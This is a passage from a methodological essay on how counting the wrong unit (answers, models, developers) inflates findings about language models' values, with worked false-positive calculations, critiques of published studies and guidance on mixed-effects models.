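This holds only if the lean is common to the whole population. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on the choice of a baseline for independence and the choice of a population of models and items. Suppose the lean of 0.2 in the third row came from web text that all three developers used. The lean is common to the population if the claim is about models trained on such text, but if the claim is about all the models that developers could train, including on quite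 different text, the whole panel departs from the population in the same way. The effective number of models could then be close to one, and we could not detect this from the six scores.

### Evidence from value tests

Studies of values rarely separate shared departures from the other two kinds of agreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close by reporting, for selected pairs of models, how likely one is to express a value when the other does. Two models from the same developer tended to express the same values, while Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which come from different developers, showed minimal correlation. This suggests that ρ is above zero for models from one developer, but a few selected pairs aren't enough to estimate its size.

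*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares the moral judgments of eight models in six languages. On stories about clear violations, every model condemned the behaviour in every language, and one model's judgments in different languages were no more alike than the judgments of different models. On contested stories, they were more alike. Agreement on items with obvious answers therefore mostly reflects the items themselves and can hide real differences between models.

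*Same Judgment, Different Yes* subtracts the average of the eight models to isolate the departures. This is sensible, but it forces the eight remainders to add up to zero on every item, so if one is high, the others must be lower on average. If all eight remainders vary equally, the average correlation between them is exactly −1/7, even if the models are unrelated. A slightly negative correlation between developers therefore isn't evidence of independence. It is more useful to check whether pairs from the same developer are more correlated than other pairs.

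The departures appear to be fairly stable features of a model. With the average removed, a model's judgments in two languages still correlated at 0.56. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language. That fell to 15 combinations when the models answered in free sentences instead of choosing labels. An estimate of ρ from one answer format may therefore not apply to another.

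A researcher without a good estimate of the correlation between models from the same developer can still calculate a range for the effective number of models. The invented panel has 24 models, four from each developer. If every pair from the same developer has the same correlation, ρ, the design effect is 1 + 3ρ. The panel is then equivalent to 15 independent models if ρ is 0.2, 9.6 if it is 0.5, and 6.5 if it is 0.9. The effective number can't fall below six unless the developers differ from the population in the same way.

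### A nuisance or a finding?

Whether similarity between developers is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

If six developers all trained their models on the same web archive, comparing those models tests only once, on one body of writing, whether training on human writing makes language models favour individual choice. Agreement among the models makes that one test look like six. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) makes the same point about researchers who use several models as stand-ins for people in a survey: "A population simulated from several models is not several populations."

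The claim might instead be about the advice people get from today's assistants. If the advice from all six developers' models is that the baker's daughter should leave, someone who distrusts one assistant and tries another will get the same advice. The similarity is the finding here, whether it came from shared data, copying or coincidence. Counting the six models as one would discard the evidence that the pattern extends across the market.

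Both readings can be correct for the same data, but the second requires evidence that the models are more alike than the questions alone would make them. People dispute whether the best-known claim of this kind meets that requirement.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests with many acceptable answers, such as requests for ideas or stories. They concluded that individual models repeat themselves and that different models produce "strikingly similar outputs". They warned that this could make human thought more uniform over time.

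Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses per request from each of 25 models. They picked the 50 most similar of the 1,250 responses and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models. If no two models overlapped, all 50 would have come from one.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a re-evaluation published in September 2026, accepts many of the measurements but disputes what they mean. It points out that if it made no difference which model wrote a response, the 50 responses would come from about 22 models. The observed figure, eight, lies between the two extremes, and nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 diverse writers.

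The re-evaluation's main objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline. They converted responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is typically about 0.1. But any two sensible responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When the re-evaluation compared responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Most of the apparent convergence could therefore be an item push.

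Some of the similarity remains under the stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues' pairs of responses exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But each of their pairs came from a single model, so this is evidence that models repeat themselves, not that models from different developers resemble one another.

The metaphor prompt gives more direct evidence about different models. Of the 2,150 responses from 43 models, 90% compared time to a river, and fewer than 5% made the next most common comparison, to a thief. The re-evaluation doesn't dispute that the models favour rivers, but it rejects the original description of the responses as two clusters, river and weaver, because weaving appeared in only 3.3%. It also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics.

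People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the prompt might lead human writers to make the same comparison. Only human responses to the same prompt can show whether the prompt itself elicits the comparison or language models share a tendency to make it. A small pilot for the re-evaluation collected some human responses, but they were dropped on suspicion that a language model had written most of them.

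A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added a human baseline, using different prompts. The researchers gave 23 open-weight models 390 prompts in 13 languages, taken from an existing collection in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from different people and 0.750 between answers from different models. The models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more similar than the human average. The other eight all included one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish outside English.

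This is good evidence that the similarity goes beyond what the prompts alone produce, but it has two weaknesses. First, the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues checked that length and the choice of similarity measure didn't explain why each model repeats itself, but they didn't run the same checks on the comparison between different models. Second, the 253 pairs provide less evidence than 253 independent comparisons would, because they come from 23 models in only five families. Davey and colleagues sensibly use the prompt as the unit in their tests, which supports a claim about these models on prompts of this kind, but a claim about developers in general would rest on a sample of five.

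The study is also evidence against treating different developers' models as copies. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models, so switching models adds more variety than asking one model again.

None of this measures values. Two models could give the baker's daughter opposite advice in very similar prose, and a measure of textual similarity might barely register the difference. To test for a hivemind in values, researchers would need people to answer the same value items as the models. They could then subtract the effect that each item has on everyone's answers and see how much the models still lean the same way.

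## Which findings about model values are inflated when the wrong unit is counted?

Suppose three of the invented panel's developers are in one country and three are in another, and developers in the two countries do not differ on average. Any gap between the two groups of models is then due to chance. A sound test at the usual 5% level would give a false positive in one such study out of twenty, but a test that counts the wrong unit can give one in most of them.

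### A false alarm in the invented panel

Suppose value scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 between developers (variance 0.0036), 0.04 between base models from the same developer (variance 0.0016), and 0.03 between fine-tunes of the same base (variance 0.0009). These figures are made up but not extreme.

The average score of one developer's four models contains one developer effect, the mean of two base effects and the mean of four fine-tune effects. Its variance is

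0.0036 + 0.0016/2 + 0.0009/4 = 0.004625

Averaging over three developers divides the variance of 0.004625 by three, and subtracting one country's average from the other's doubles the result. The gap therefore has a variance of about 0.0031 and a true standard error of about 0.056.

A researcher who treats the 24 models as independent calculates the variance of a single model's score as 0.0036 + 0.0016 + 0.0009 = 0.0061. With 12 models per country, this gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.0061/12), or 0.032, so the researcher would call any gap beyond 1.96 × 0.032 = 0.063 significant. But 0.063 is 1.13 true standard errors, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large 26% of the time.

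A researcher who counts answers starts from the variance of a single answer, which is about 0.25 if the models are fairly evenly split. With 12,000 answers per country, the claimed standard error is √(2 × 0.25/12,000), or 0.006. Any gap above 0.013 looks significant, and 82% of studies would find a gap that large.

| What the test counts | Number per country | Claimed standard error | False-positive rate |
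|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12,000 | 0.006 | 82% |
| Models | 12 | 0.032 | 26% |
| Base models | 6 | 0.043 | 13% |
| Developers | 3 | 0.056 | 5% |

The calculation assumes that effects are normally distributed, that the panel is perfectly balanced, and that each item shifts all the models' scores equally, so the items cancel out of the gap. It ignores the noise from sampling answers, which would barely change the true standard error. It also treats the variances as known. A real t-test on the 24 models has to estimate the variance from their scores, and related models vary less among themselves than unrelated ones, so its false-positive rate would be closer to 30%. A test on six developers also needs a stricter cutoff than 1.96 to keep its rate at 5%.

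The rates depend on the variances. If the standard deviation between developers were 0.03 instead of 0.06, counting models would give false positives 19% of the time and counting answers 72%. Adding models from the same developers raises the false positive rate. With ten fine-tunes of each base instead of two, the panel would have 120 models, and counting every model would give false positives 61% of the time. The true standard error would hardly change, because there would still be only three developers per country.

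### Between clusters or within them

Whether ignoring clusters inflates a finding depends on whether the compared trait varies between clusters or within them. A developer's country is the same for all of its models, so a comparison of countries includes every difference between developers, and ignoring the clusters makes the standard error too small. But if each base model has one fine-tune made with a new method and one made with a standard method, the two methods can be compared within each base. Ignoring the pairs then makes the standard error too large and can hide a real effect.

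In the invented panel, the difference between two siblings has a variance of 2 × 0.0009, so the average over 12 pairs has a standard error of 0.012. A researcher who ignores the pairing and compares 12 models with 12 gets a standard error of 0.032, as before. If the new method really raises value scores by 0.04 on every base, the paired comparison would detect this about 90% of the time, and the unpaired one only 3%.

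One formula covers both cases. With clusters of m models each, the true variance of the comparison is the naive variance multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρₓρᵧ

where ρᵧ is the correlation between the value scores of two models in a cluster, and ρₓ is the corresponding correlation for the trait. For country, ρₓ is 1. Each developer has four models, whose scores correlate at 0.68 on average, so the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.68, or about 3. For the fine-tuning method, two siblings always have opposite values of the trait, so ρₓ is −1. Their scores correlate at 0.85, so the factor is 0.15. A trait that researchers assign at random, without regard to the clusters, has a ρₓ near zero, and ignoring the clusters then does little harm.

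Most traits that people compare across released models, such as country or openness, vary mainly between developers, but size, reasoning ability and prompt language often vary within a developer's models or within a single model.

Counting raw answers would still be a mistake in a comparison within bases. In the example, counting 12,000 answers per method would give a standard error of 0.006, half the true figure.

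### Do models' values converge as they grow?

One influential claim about scale comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 18 open and five proprietary language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated a utility for every outcome, a number representing how strongly the model favours it.

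Mazeika and colleagues then compared each model's list of utilities with every other model's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. More capable models, as measured by MMLU scores, had more similar utilities. They call this "utility convergence" and suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes it.

K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 23 models make 253. These pairs are not independent observations, because each model appears in 22 of them and each pair shares a model with 42 others. If one model's utilities were badly measured, its similarities to all 22 other models would fall together.

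How much information this overlap removes depends on r, the correlation between the similarities of two pairs that share a model. With K models, the design effect for the average similarity is 1 + 2(K − 2)r. If some models are more typical than others, and nothing else affects the similarities, r is 0.5. For 23 models the design effect is then 22, so the 253 pairs are as informative as 11.5 independent ones. This makes sense, because 23 models can form only 11 pairs that have no models in common. If r is 0.2, the 253 pairs are as informative as about 27 independent ones.

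Mazeika and colleagues present the convergence in two plots, one of which is the full matrix of similarities between models. Fitting a line through all the pairs as if they were independent would give a p-value that is far too small. One solution is to shuffle the MMLU scores among the models many times, leaving the matrix intact, and count how often the shuffled scores produce a trend as strong as the real one.

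The other plot shows how much each model's utilities differ from those of the four models with the closest MMLU scores. Neighbouring points on this plot share many models, so the curve looks smoother than it would if the points were independent. The 23 models could form only four separate groups of five.

Shuffling individual models doesn't account for how they are related. If the most capable models in a panel come from only two or three developers, they could be alike because they share a developer, not because they are large. Mazeika and colleagues say that the pattern holds across different classes of model, which is some evidence against this explanation. A stronger check would recalculate the trend using only pairs of models from different developers.

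Even if models are counted correctly, measurement noise could explain why larger models' values look more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that smaller models give less consistent preferences, and noise in two lists of utilities lowers the correlation between them. Suppose two models' true utilities correlate at 0.9. If noise accounts for half the variance in each measured list, the measured correlation will be 0.45. If it accounts for only 5%, the measured correlation will be about 0.86. Measured similarity could therefore rise with scale even if the underlying values never converged. The convergence may still be real, and estimating the reliability of each model's measured utilities would help to separate the two explanations.

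### Training data and openness

A single model family can make training data appear to have an effect. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, such as good grammar. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action and the number of grammatical errors varied independently. People's ratings of the two correlated at only 0.05. But many models rated a sentence's grammar lower when the sentence described something immoral, and for Qwen2.5 7B the two ratings correlated at 0.46.

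Cho and colleagues tested about 30 models and looked for properties that predict this "entanglement". Models with more pretraining data had less of it, with a statistically significant correlation of −0.71. But Cho and colleagues say the result "appears to be driven by" the Qwen3 family, and they report that entanglement is fairly consistent within families. For a second form of entanglement, between morality and price, the correlation with training data was only −0.06.

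A few siblings can inflate a correlation, as an invented example shows. Nine unrelated models were trained on 5, 10 or 15 trillion tokens and have an entanglement of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, with one model for each combination, so the correlation between tokens and entanglement is zero. Adding three siblings, all trained on 36 trillion tokens and all with an entanglement of 0.05, changes the correlation to −0.86 (p ≈ 0.0003). Replacing the three siblings with their average weakens it to −0.72 (p = 0.02).

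Counting the family once therefore makes the evidence much weaker. The remaining correlation still depends on a single family, which may differ from the others in many ways besides the amount of training data. Separating the effect of training data from the effects of those other differences would require several more families with very large training sets.

Counting each model separately can also hide a real effect of model size. Cho and colleagues found almost no correlation between entanglement and the number of parameters (0.03), and they take this as evidence that small models do not entangle values merely because they lack the capacity to keep the concepts apart. But size varies within families, and large differences between families can mask a trend within each one. Comparing models from the same family would be a more sensitive test. Qwen2.5's smallest and largest tested versions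 had correlations of 0.46 and 0.39, so any effect of size in that family may be small.

Cho and colleagues found the confusion of morality with grammar largely in open models and not in closed ones. Most developers in the panel supplied only one type, so this is mainly a comparison between developers. Google and OpenAI supplied both, which allows a comparison within each developer. Two of Google's open Gemma models had significant correlations (0.33 and 0.40), while none of the closed models did. Two developers are too few to settle whether openness matters, but comparing the models within each one gives better evidence than counting open and closed models across the panel.

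The same issue arises in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), which compared 25 models on a reasoning task and gathered model answers on a scale comparable to its human sample. At least nine of the closed models came from four developers, so extra answers could not make a comparison of open and closed models much more reliable. The study found that openness did not predict accuracy. Counting too many observations usually creates false differences, so it is unlikely to explain this result.

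### Comparisons within a family

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing models that share a developer. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, did this to check whether model size matters. They described situations in which a government restricts a right, such as freedom of movement after a hurricane, and scored each model's endorsement of the restriction from 1 to 5. They compared four sizes of Qwen 3, three of Gemma 3 and three Mistral models, and found no systematic relationship between size and endorsement.

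A family with unusually high scores can't create a false effect of size in this comparison. But for a claim about families in general, the sample size is three, not ten. Even if endorsement had risen with size in all three families, a sign test would have given a p-value of 0.25. The check can rule out a large, consistent effect but not a modest one.

Samway and colleagues' main result about language is better supported. They translated the same 144 scenarios into seven other languages and compared each model with itself, scenario by scenario. GPT-3.5's average score, for example, was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Differences between models cannot inflate this comparison, and the scenario is a reasonable unit for a claim about one model. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing 11 models, and they say their findings may not apply to all language models.

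Another finding from Samway and colleagues illustrates that the between-or-within rule applies to items as well as models. All 11 models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights, such as a fair trial. To compare different scenarios, the researchers used a test that treats the scenarios as independent. But each right appears in six English scenarios, always in the same category, so the 36 scenarios about economic, social and cultural rights cover only six rights, and the 108 about political and civil rights cover only 18.

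For a claim about the two categories in general, the natural unit is therefore the individual right, and the comparison is between six rights and 18. The difference could easily remain after this recount, because it was highly significant in the original analysis. But the two groups overlap, because the rights to own property and to move freely, which are classified as political and civil, were among those that models most readily agreed to limit.

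*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also compared models within families. The study asked 44 models how closely pieces of advice matched their own thoughts, and used the ratings to score ten basic values, such as benevolence and tradition. Larger models in a family had more distinct priorities, while smaller ones scored similarly on all ten values.

The sample size for this claim is again the number of families, and Han and colleagues sensibly check several. Part of the pattern could come from the measurement, because they presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results. A small model that tended to pick the first option regardless of the question would average close to the middle of the scale for every value.

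Han and colleagues also found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, scored significantly higher on benevolence than the average of other GPT models. They suggest that reasoning step by step may reinforce ethical tendencies. But the two models probably share much of their training, so on their own they are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The general claim therefore depends mostly on models from other developers, and Han and colleagues report the same pattern in several other families.

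### Country of origin

Claims about countries are the most easily inflated, but the evidence varies a lot between studies, and even between claims in the same study.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. Each model then judged, in a new conversation, how positive its own description was. They used up to six languages per model and counted each model-language pair as a "respondent", for a total of 77.

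The choice of models is a strength because the 19 models come from 17 organisations, so few share a developer. Models from different organisations may still be related, however. Vikhr Nemo 12B, one of the three Russian models, appears from its name and size to be a fine-tune of a French model, Mistral's Nemo 12B.

Counting each model-language pair as a separate respondent brings back some of the dependence. Buyl and colleagues described each region's models by averaging over all the respondents from that region. They list six supported languages for Alibaba's Qwen and two for each of the other three Chinese models, so Qwen may account for half of the Chinese average. The regions also differ in their mix of languages, and the study found that language affects the answers. Averaging each model over its languages first would give the models equal weight, and comparing regions within a single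 language would remove the differences in language mix.

Their most striking comparison tests, for each political figure, whether scores from the four Chinese models, prompted in Chinese, differ from those of six models from five American companies, prompted in English. Treating each model as one observation is correct here, except for the two from Meta, but ten scores give little evidence about any one person. Even if every Chinese model gave a higher score than every American model, the two-sided p-value would be 2/210, or about 0.01. Luck alone could separate the two groups completely for up to about 38 of the roughly 4,000 people.

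Buyl and colleagues display the 40 people with the largest differences, and the pattern in the names is too clear for luck to be a good explanation. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. But the comparison changes country and language together, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from where the developers are.

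Their comparisons within countries need a different unit. To compare Google's Gemini with xAI's Grok, they treated each political figure as an observation and tested whether the gap between the two models was larger for figures with a given political leaning. That unit suits a claim about those two models. Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty. Such differences between models from one country also add to the error in any comparison between countries.

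*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the survey answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of thousands of people in the two countries. One survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, covers values such as care and loyalty. The other, part of the World Values Survey, asks whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. Haslett and colleagues averaged each model's answers to each question over 20 runs, then measured how similar they were to each person's answers.

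The study's main result is that all 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. This result doesn't depend on differences between Chinese and American developers, because the researchers compared every model with people from both countries. The models come from 11 companies (counting Baichuan separately, although the study lists its model under Baidu). If each company had been equally likely to lean either way, all 11 would have leaned towards Americans in only about one in 2,000 studies. Shared training data may help explain the lean, but users of these models would still encounter it.

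A second claim is that Chinese models lean slightly less towards Americans. The number of companies matters a great deal here. In the analysis that varied the prompt's language and the model's assigned nationality, each row was one person paired with one model in one condition. With 1,032 people, 20 models and six conditions, the moral questionnaire would provide about 124,000 rows. Haslett and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression, which treats the rows as independent. The effect of a person's nationality matching the model's country was 0.004 on this questionnaire, with a standard error of 0.001. It was 0.008 on the World Values Survey questions, with the same standard error and a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

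Those rows contain many people but only four American companies and seven Chinese ones. A simpler analysis of the World Values Survey questions, which assigned no nationalities and included eight Chinese and seven American models, illustrates what a recount could change. On average, the models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people by 0.30, and this gap was 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. If the gap varied between models from the same country with a standard deviation of only 0.03, the standard error of the difference would be 0.03 × √(1/8 + 1/7), or about 0.016, even if all 15 models were independent. The difference would then fall just short of significance. Nobody has published this recount, and the real spread could be smaller or larger.

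Another pair of results suggests that the published standard errors are too small. On the moral questionnaire, assigning a model its own country's nationality shifted its answers more than assigning the other country's did, with an interaction of 0.013. On the World Values Survey questions, the effect reversed, with an interaction of −0.014. Both interactions had a standard error of 0.002 and very small p-values. The two surveys might work in opposite ways, but a few unusual models could also produce the reversal. Haslett and colleagues describe the effects of country as small, and their main conclusion does not rely on them.

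A country average is especially hard to interpret when it covers very few models. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of unequal power, and included two Chinese models. Qwen's scores closely matched published values for China, but DeepSeek's did not, and on acceptance of unequal power DeepSeek resembled the American models. The study suggests that both may capture valid perspectives on Chinese culture, and that in aggregate they closely reflect Chinese values.

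The average of Qwen's and DeepSeek's scores can be close to China's published score even if neither model is typical of Chinese developers. With only two observations, a standard 95% interval for the population average extends more than six times the gap between the scores on either side of their average. If the scores differed by 0.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, the interval would be almost as wide as the scale. The difference between the two models is therefore more informative than their average.

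### What happened when researchers recounted nations

Researchers who compare countries have faced this problem for much longer. Neighbouring nations influence each other and share a climate, and nations with a common ancestry inherit similar languages and customs. Anthropologists have long worried about counting such societies as independent, a difficulty known as Galton's problem.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited papers, half on economic development and half on cultural values. Only 42% of the development papers and 8% of the values papers included at least one analysis that accounted for links between nations. Newer papers were no more likely to include one than older papers.

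They then simulated pairs of unrelated traits in 236 nations. When 80% of the variation in both traits followed geography, an ordinary regression found a false relationship in 77% of the simulations. When both traits followed shared linguistic ancestry to the same degree, the rate was 36%. False positives became more common as clustering grew stronger in both traits, which is consistent with the product ρₓρᵧ in the earlier formula.

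Common corrections for similarity among nations often failed. Comparing nations only within continents still gave false positives 35% of the time under strong geographic clustering, because nearby countries on a continent remain alike. Comparing them within language families gave false positives 32% of the time under strong ancestral clustering. A similar problem could arise for language models if a researcher groups them by developer but ignores that two developers share a base model.

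The most successful methods specified how closely each pair of nations was related. A matrix of linguistic proximity removed the excess false positives when the traits followed linguistic ancestry. When the traits followed geography, a comparable method cut the false positive rate from 77% to 23% and could still detect moderate real relationships.

Claessens and colleagues also re-analysed 12 published correlations after reproducing them. Once they allowed for geography or ancestry, the intervals included zero for four of the six correlations about economic development and two of the six about cultural values. Some correlations shrank by as much as half, while others held up well. The re-analyses mostly used the simplest version of each published result, without the original papers' other controls, and Claessens and colleagues say they can't reject those papers' claims outright.

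In a preregistered comment, *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, other researchers dispute the simulations' finding about which method is best. "Leakage" usually means that an analysis uses information that would not be available in practice. In a simulation, that could happen if the analysis uses the same map of relationships that generated the data. Claessens and colleagues reply in *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process* that the common controls leave too many false positives whether or not a better method exists. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) has since revisited the question.

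The dispute matters for language models because there is no agreed account of how their values are related. Researchers comparing nations can at least start from geographic distances and language family trees, but a family tree of models leaves out the links created by shared training data.

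## How does a mixed-effects model handle nested and crossed sources of variation?

Averaging the invented panel to one score per developer gives six numbers and allows a defensible test, but it discards all information about base models, fine-tunes and items. A mixed-effects model, named for its mixture of fixed and random effects, keeps all 24,000 answers and includes a separate term for each source of resemblance among them.

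### The model for the invented panel

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether value scores differ between developers in two countries. The model splits each answer, scored 1 for A and 0 otherwise, into parts:

answer = μ + βx + D + B + F + I + M + ε

- μ is the overall mean for the first country.
- x is 0 for developers in the first country and 1 for those in the second, so β is the gap between the countries.
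- D is how far a developer departs from its country's average, B how far a base departs from its developer's average, and F how far a fine-tune departs from its base's average. These terms are nested.
- I is an item's push on every model, and is crossed with the other terms.
- M is one fine-tune's unusual reaction to one item.
- ε is the luck of a single answer.

μ and β are fixed effects. The other terms are random effects (with ε as the residual), and for each of them the software estimates a variance. Treating developers as random suits only a claim about developers in general.

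In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula is

`answer ~ country + (1 | developer/base/finetune) + (1 | item) + (1 | finetune:item)`

`(1 | item)` gives each item its own starting level. The slashes create separate terms for developers, bases within developers and fine-tunes within bases. Every fine-tune needs a unique name. If the spreadsheet labels the two fine-tunes of each base "1" and "2", the last term treats fine-tune 1 of every base as the same model.

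The variances in this table come from the earlier examples. The last column divides each variance by the number of units at that level and gives the result as a share of the total variance of the panel's overall average.

| Source | Variance | Share of one answer's variance | Number in the panel | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (D) | 0.0036 | 1.5% | 6 | 40% |
| Base (B) | 0.0016 | 0.7% | 12 | 9% |
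| Fine-tune (F) | 0.0009 | 0.4% | 24 | 2% |
| Item (I) | 0.072 | 29% | 100 | 48% |
| Fine-tune by item (M) | 0.018 | 7% | 2,400 | 0.5% |
| Answer noise (ε) | 0.15 | 61% | 24,000 | 0.4% |

Developers account for 1.5% of the variance of a single answer but 40% of the variance of the average, because there are only six of them. A researcher who looked only at the third column might make the serious mistake of dropping the developer term as negligible.

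For the gap between the countries, I cancels out because both groups answered the same items. The standard error is 0.056, as in the earlier calculation, and nearly all of it comes from D and B.

### Random slopes

The formula lets developers differ in their baseline score but assumes that the predictor has the same effect for every developer. That assumption can easily be wrong for a fine-tuning method, which might raise one developer's value scores by 0.09 and lower another's by 0.01. A random slope, written `(1 + method | developer)`, lets the effect vary by developer. The problem can't arise for country, because each developer has only one.

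Suppose that each of the 12 sibling pairs has one model made with a new method, and that the method's effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the average effect is then √(0.0018/12 + 0.0025/6), or 0.024. A mixed-effects model without a random slope for developer treats the 12 differences as independent and typically gives a standard error of about 0.018.

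Items can need slopes too, because the gap between the two countries' models may be larger on an item about obeying one's parents than on one about office etiquette. If the gap varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.1, the term `(1 + country | item)` adds 0.01/100 to the variance of the average gap, which is tiny compared with the existing 0.0031. With ten items instead of 100, it would increase the variance by about a third. Lin advises adding slopes for any condition that varies within a cluster or an item, unless the software fails to find a stable solution.

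### Partial pooling

A mixed model can also estimate each developer's own level. It pulls these estimates towards the overall mean, more strongly when the developer's data are noisier. This is called partial pooling, and it is a compromise between treating the developers as identical and estimating each one separately.

Suppose, ignoring country, that one developer's four language models average 0.66 and the overall mean is 0.58. The developer variance is 0.0036, and the two bases and four fine-tunes add noise of 0.0016/2 + 0.0009/4 = 0.0010 to the developer's average. The mixed-effects model keeps 0.0036/0.0046, or 78%, of the 0.08 gap and estimates the developer's mean as 0.64. If the developer had only one language model, also scoring 0.66, the noise would be 0.0025 and the estimate would be 0.63.

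*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows the benefit with two models and three question-answering tasks, one of which has few questions. A hierarchical model dampens the extra noise from the small task. But partial pooling also shrinks real outliers. If one developer had deliberately trained its models to favour A, the hierarchical model would still pull that developer's estimate towards the others, because it assumes that all the developers come from one bell-shaped distribution.

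### Answers that are either A or B

The equation can predict impossible probabilities. If it adds 12 percentage points for the second country's models on every item, it predicts that they will choose A 107% of the time on an item where the first country's models choose A 95% of the time.

The logistic version applies the same terms to the log-odds of choosing A, which can take any value. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.62 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97. The equation drops ε because the probability determines how much the answers vary. lme4 fits this version with its `glmer` function and the same random terms. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends this class of models for AI benchmarks, partly because these models also estimate each item's difficulty.

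A logistic coefficient describes the change in log-odds for a given model on a given item, not the change in the average value score. The earlier model chose A with probability 0.9 on half of its items and 0.3 on the rest. Adding 1 to the log-odds on every item raises these probabilities to 0.96 and 0.54, and their average from 0.60 to 0.75, but the log-odds of the average rise by only 0.69. To estimate a difference in value scores, researchers should therefore convert the results back to probabilities and average them over the items.

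The choice of scale can also change small variance components. When Messing refitted the decomposition of MMLU scores on the log-odds scale, the share of variance from prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, while items remained the largest source at 71.4%.

At temperature 0, most answers are the same on every repeat, so most observed probabilities are exactly 0 or 1 and their log-odds are infinite. The estimated variance of M can then become very large. Analysts can avoid this by keeping one answer per model and item and dropping M from the formula.

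### Six models and 1,497 questions

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how much a mixed-effects model's results depend on including the right terms. It compared six open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models' accuracies ranged only from 23.8% to 29.1%, so the ranking wasn't obvious from the averages.

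Mandujano Reyes treated the language models as fixed effects and began with a random intercept for subject alone, `(1 | category)`. The standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157, about what a test would give if the models had answered separate sets of questions. Adding a term for each question within its subject, `(1 | category:question)`, reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test.

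The subject term did little because all six models answered questions from every subject, so a hard subject cancels out of the difference between two models. The comparison needed to account for the difficulty of individual questions, which the first fit had left in its noise term. The two standard errors imply a noise variance of about 0.184 without the question term and 0.127 with it, so differences between questions accounted for nearly a third of the original noise variance. Leaving out the question term made the standard error too large, as ignoring clusters usually does when the comparison is made within them.

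Including the questions also strengthened the overall test of whether the six models differ. An analysis of variance that ignored which question each score came from gave F = 2.90 and p = 0.013. Blocking by question, which means comparing the models' scores within each question, gave F = 4.45 and p = 0.0005. The Friedman test, which uses only the models' ranks on each question and so doesn't assume normally distributed errors, also gave p = 0.0005.

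Six models make 15 pairs, and testing all of them creates a multiple-comparisons problem. In a simulation with four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found that testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. That is less than the 26% expected from six independent tests, because tests that share a model tend to give false positives together, but still far above 5%. Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced the rate to 4%.

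In the real data, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, with or without pairing, and only three did after correction. Two of those three were also significant in the mixed model. The third, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, had p = 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. A ranking shouldn't rely on that pair, because two defensible analyses gave different results for it.

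The mixed model's 0.0130 depends on the assumption that every pair of models is equally correlated across questions. This is doubtful for related models such as Yi-6B and its chat version, which are both in the panel and probably miss many of the same questions. Adding a term such as `(1 | base:question)` would allow models with the same base to be more correlated. Paired tests avoid the problem because they estimate each pair's variance separately.

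The six models come from only three developers, so the analysis can rank these six but can't support a claim about open models in general.

### Reading the variance shares

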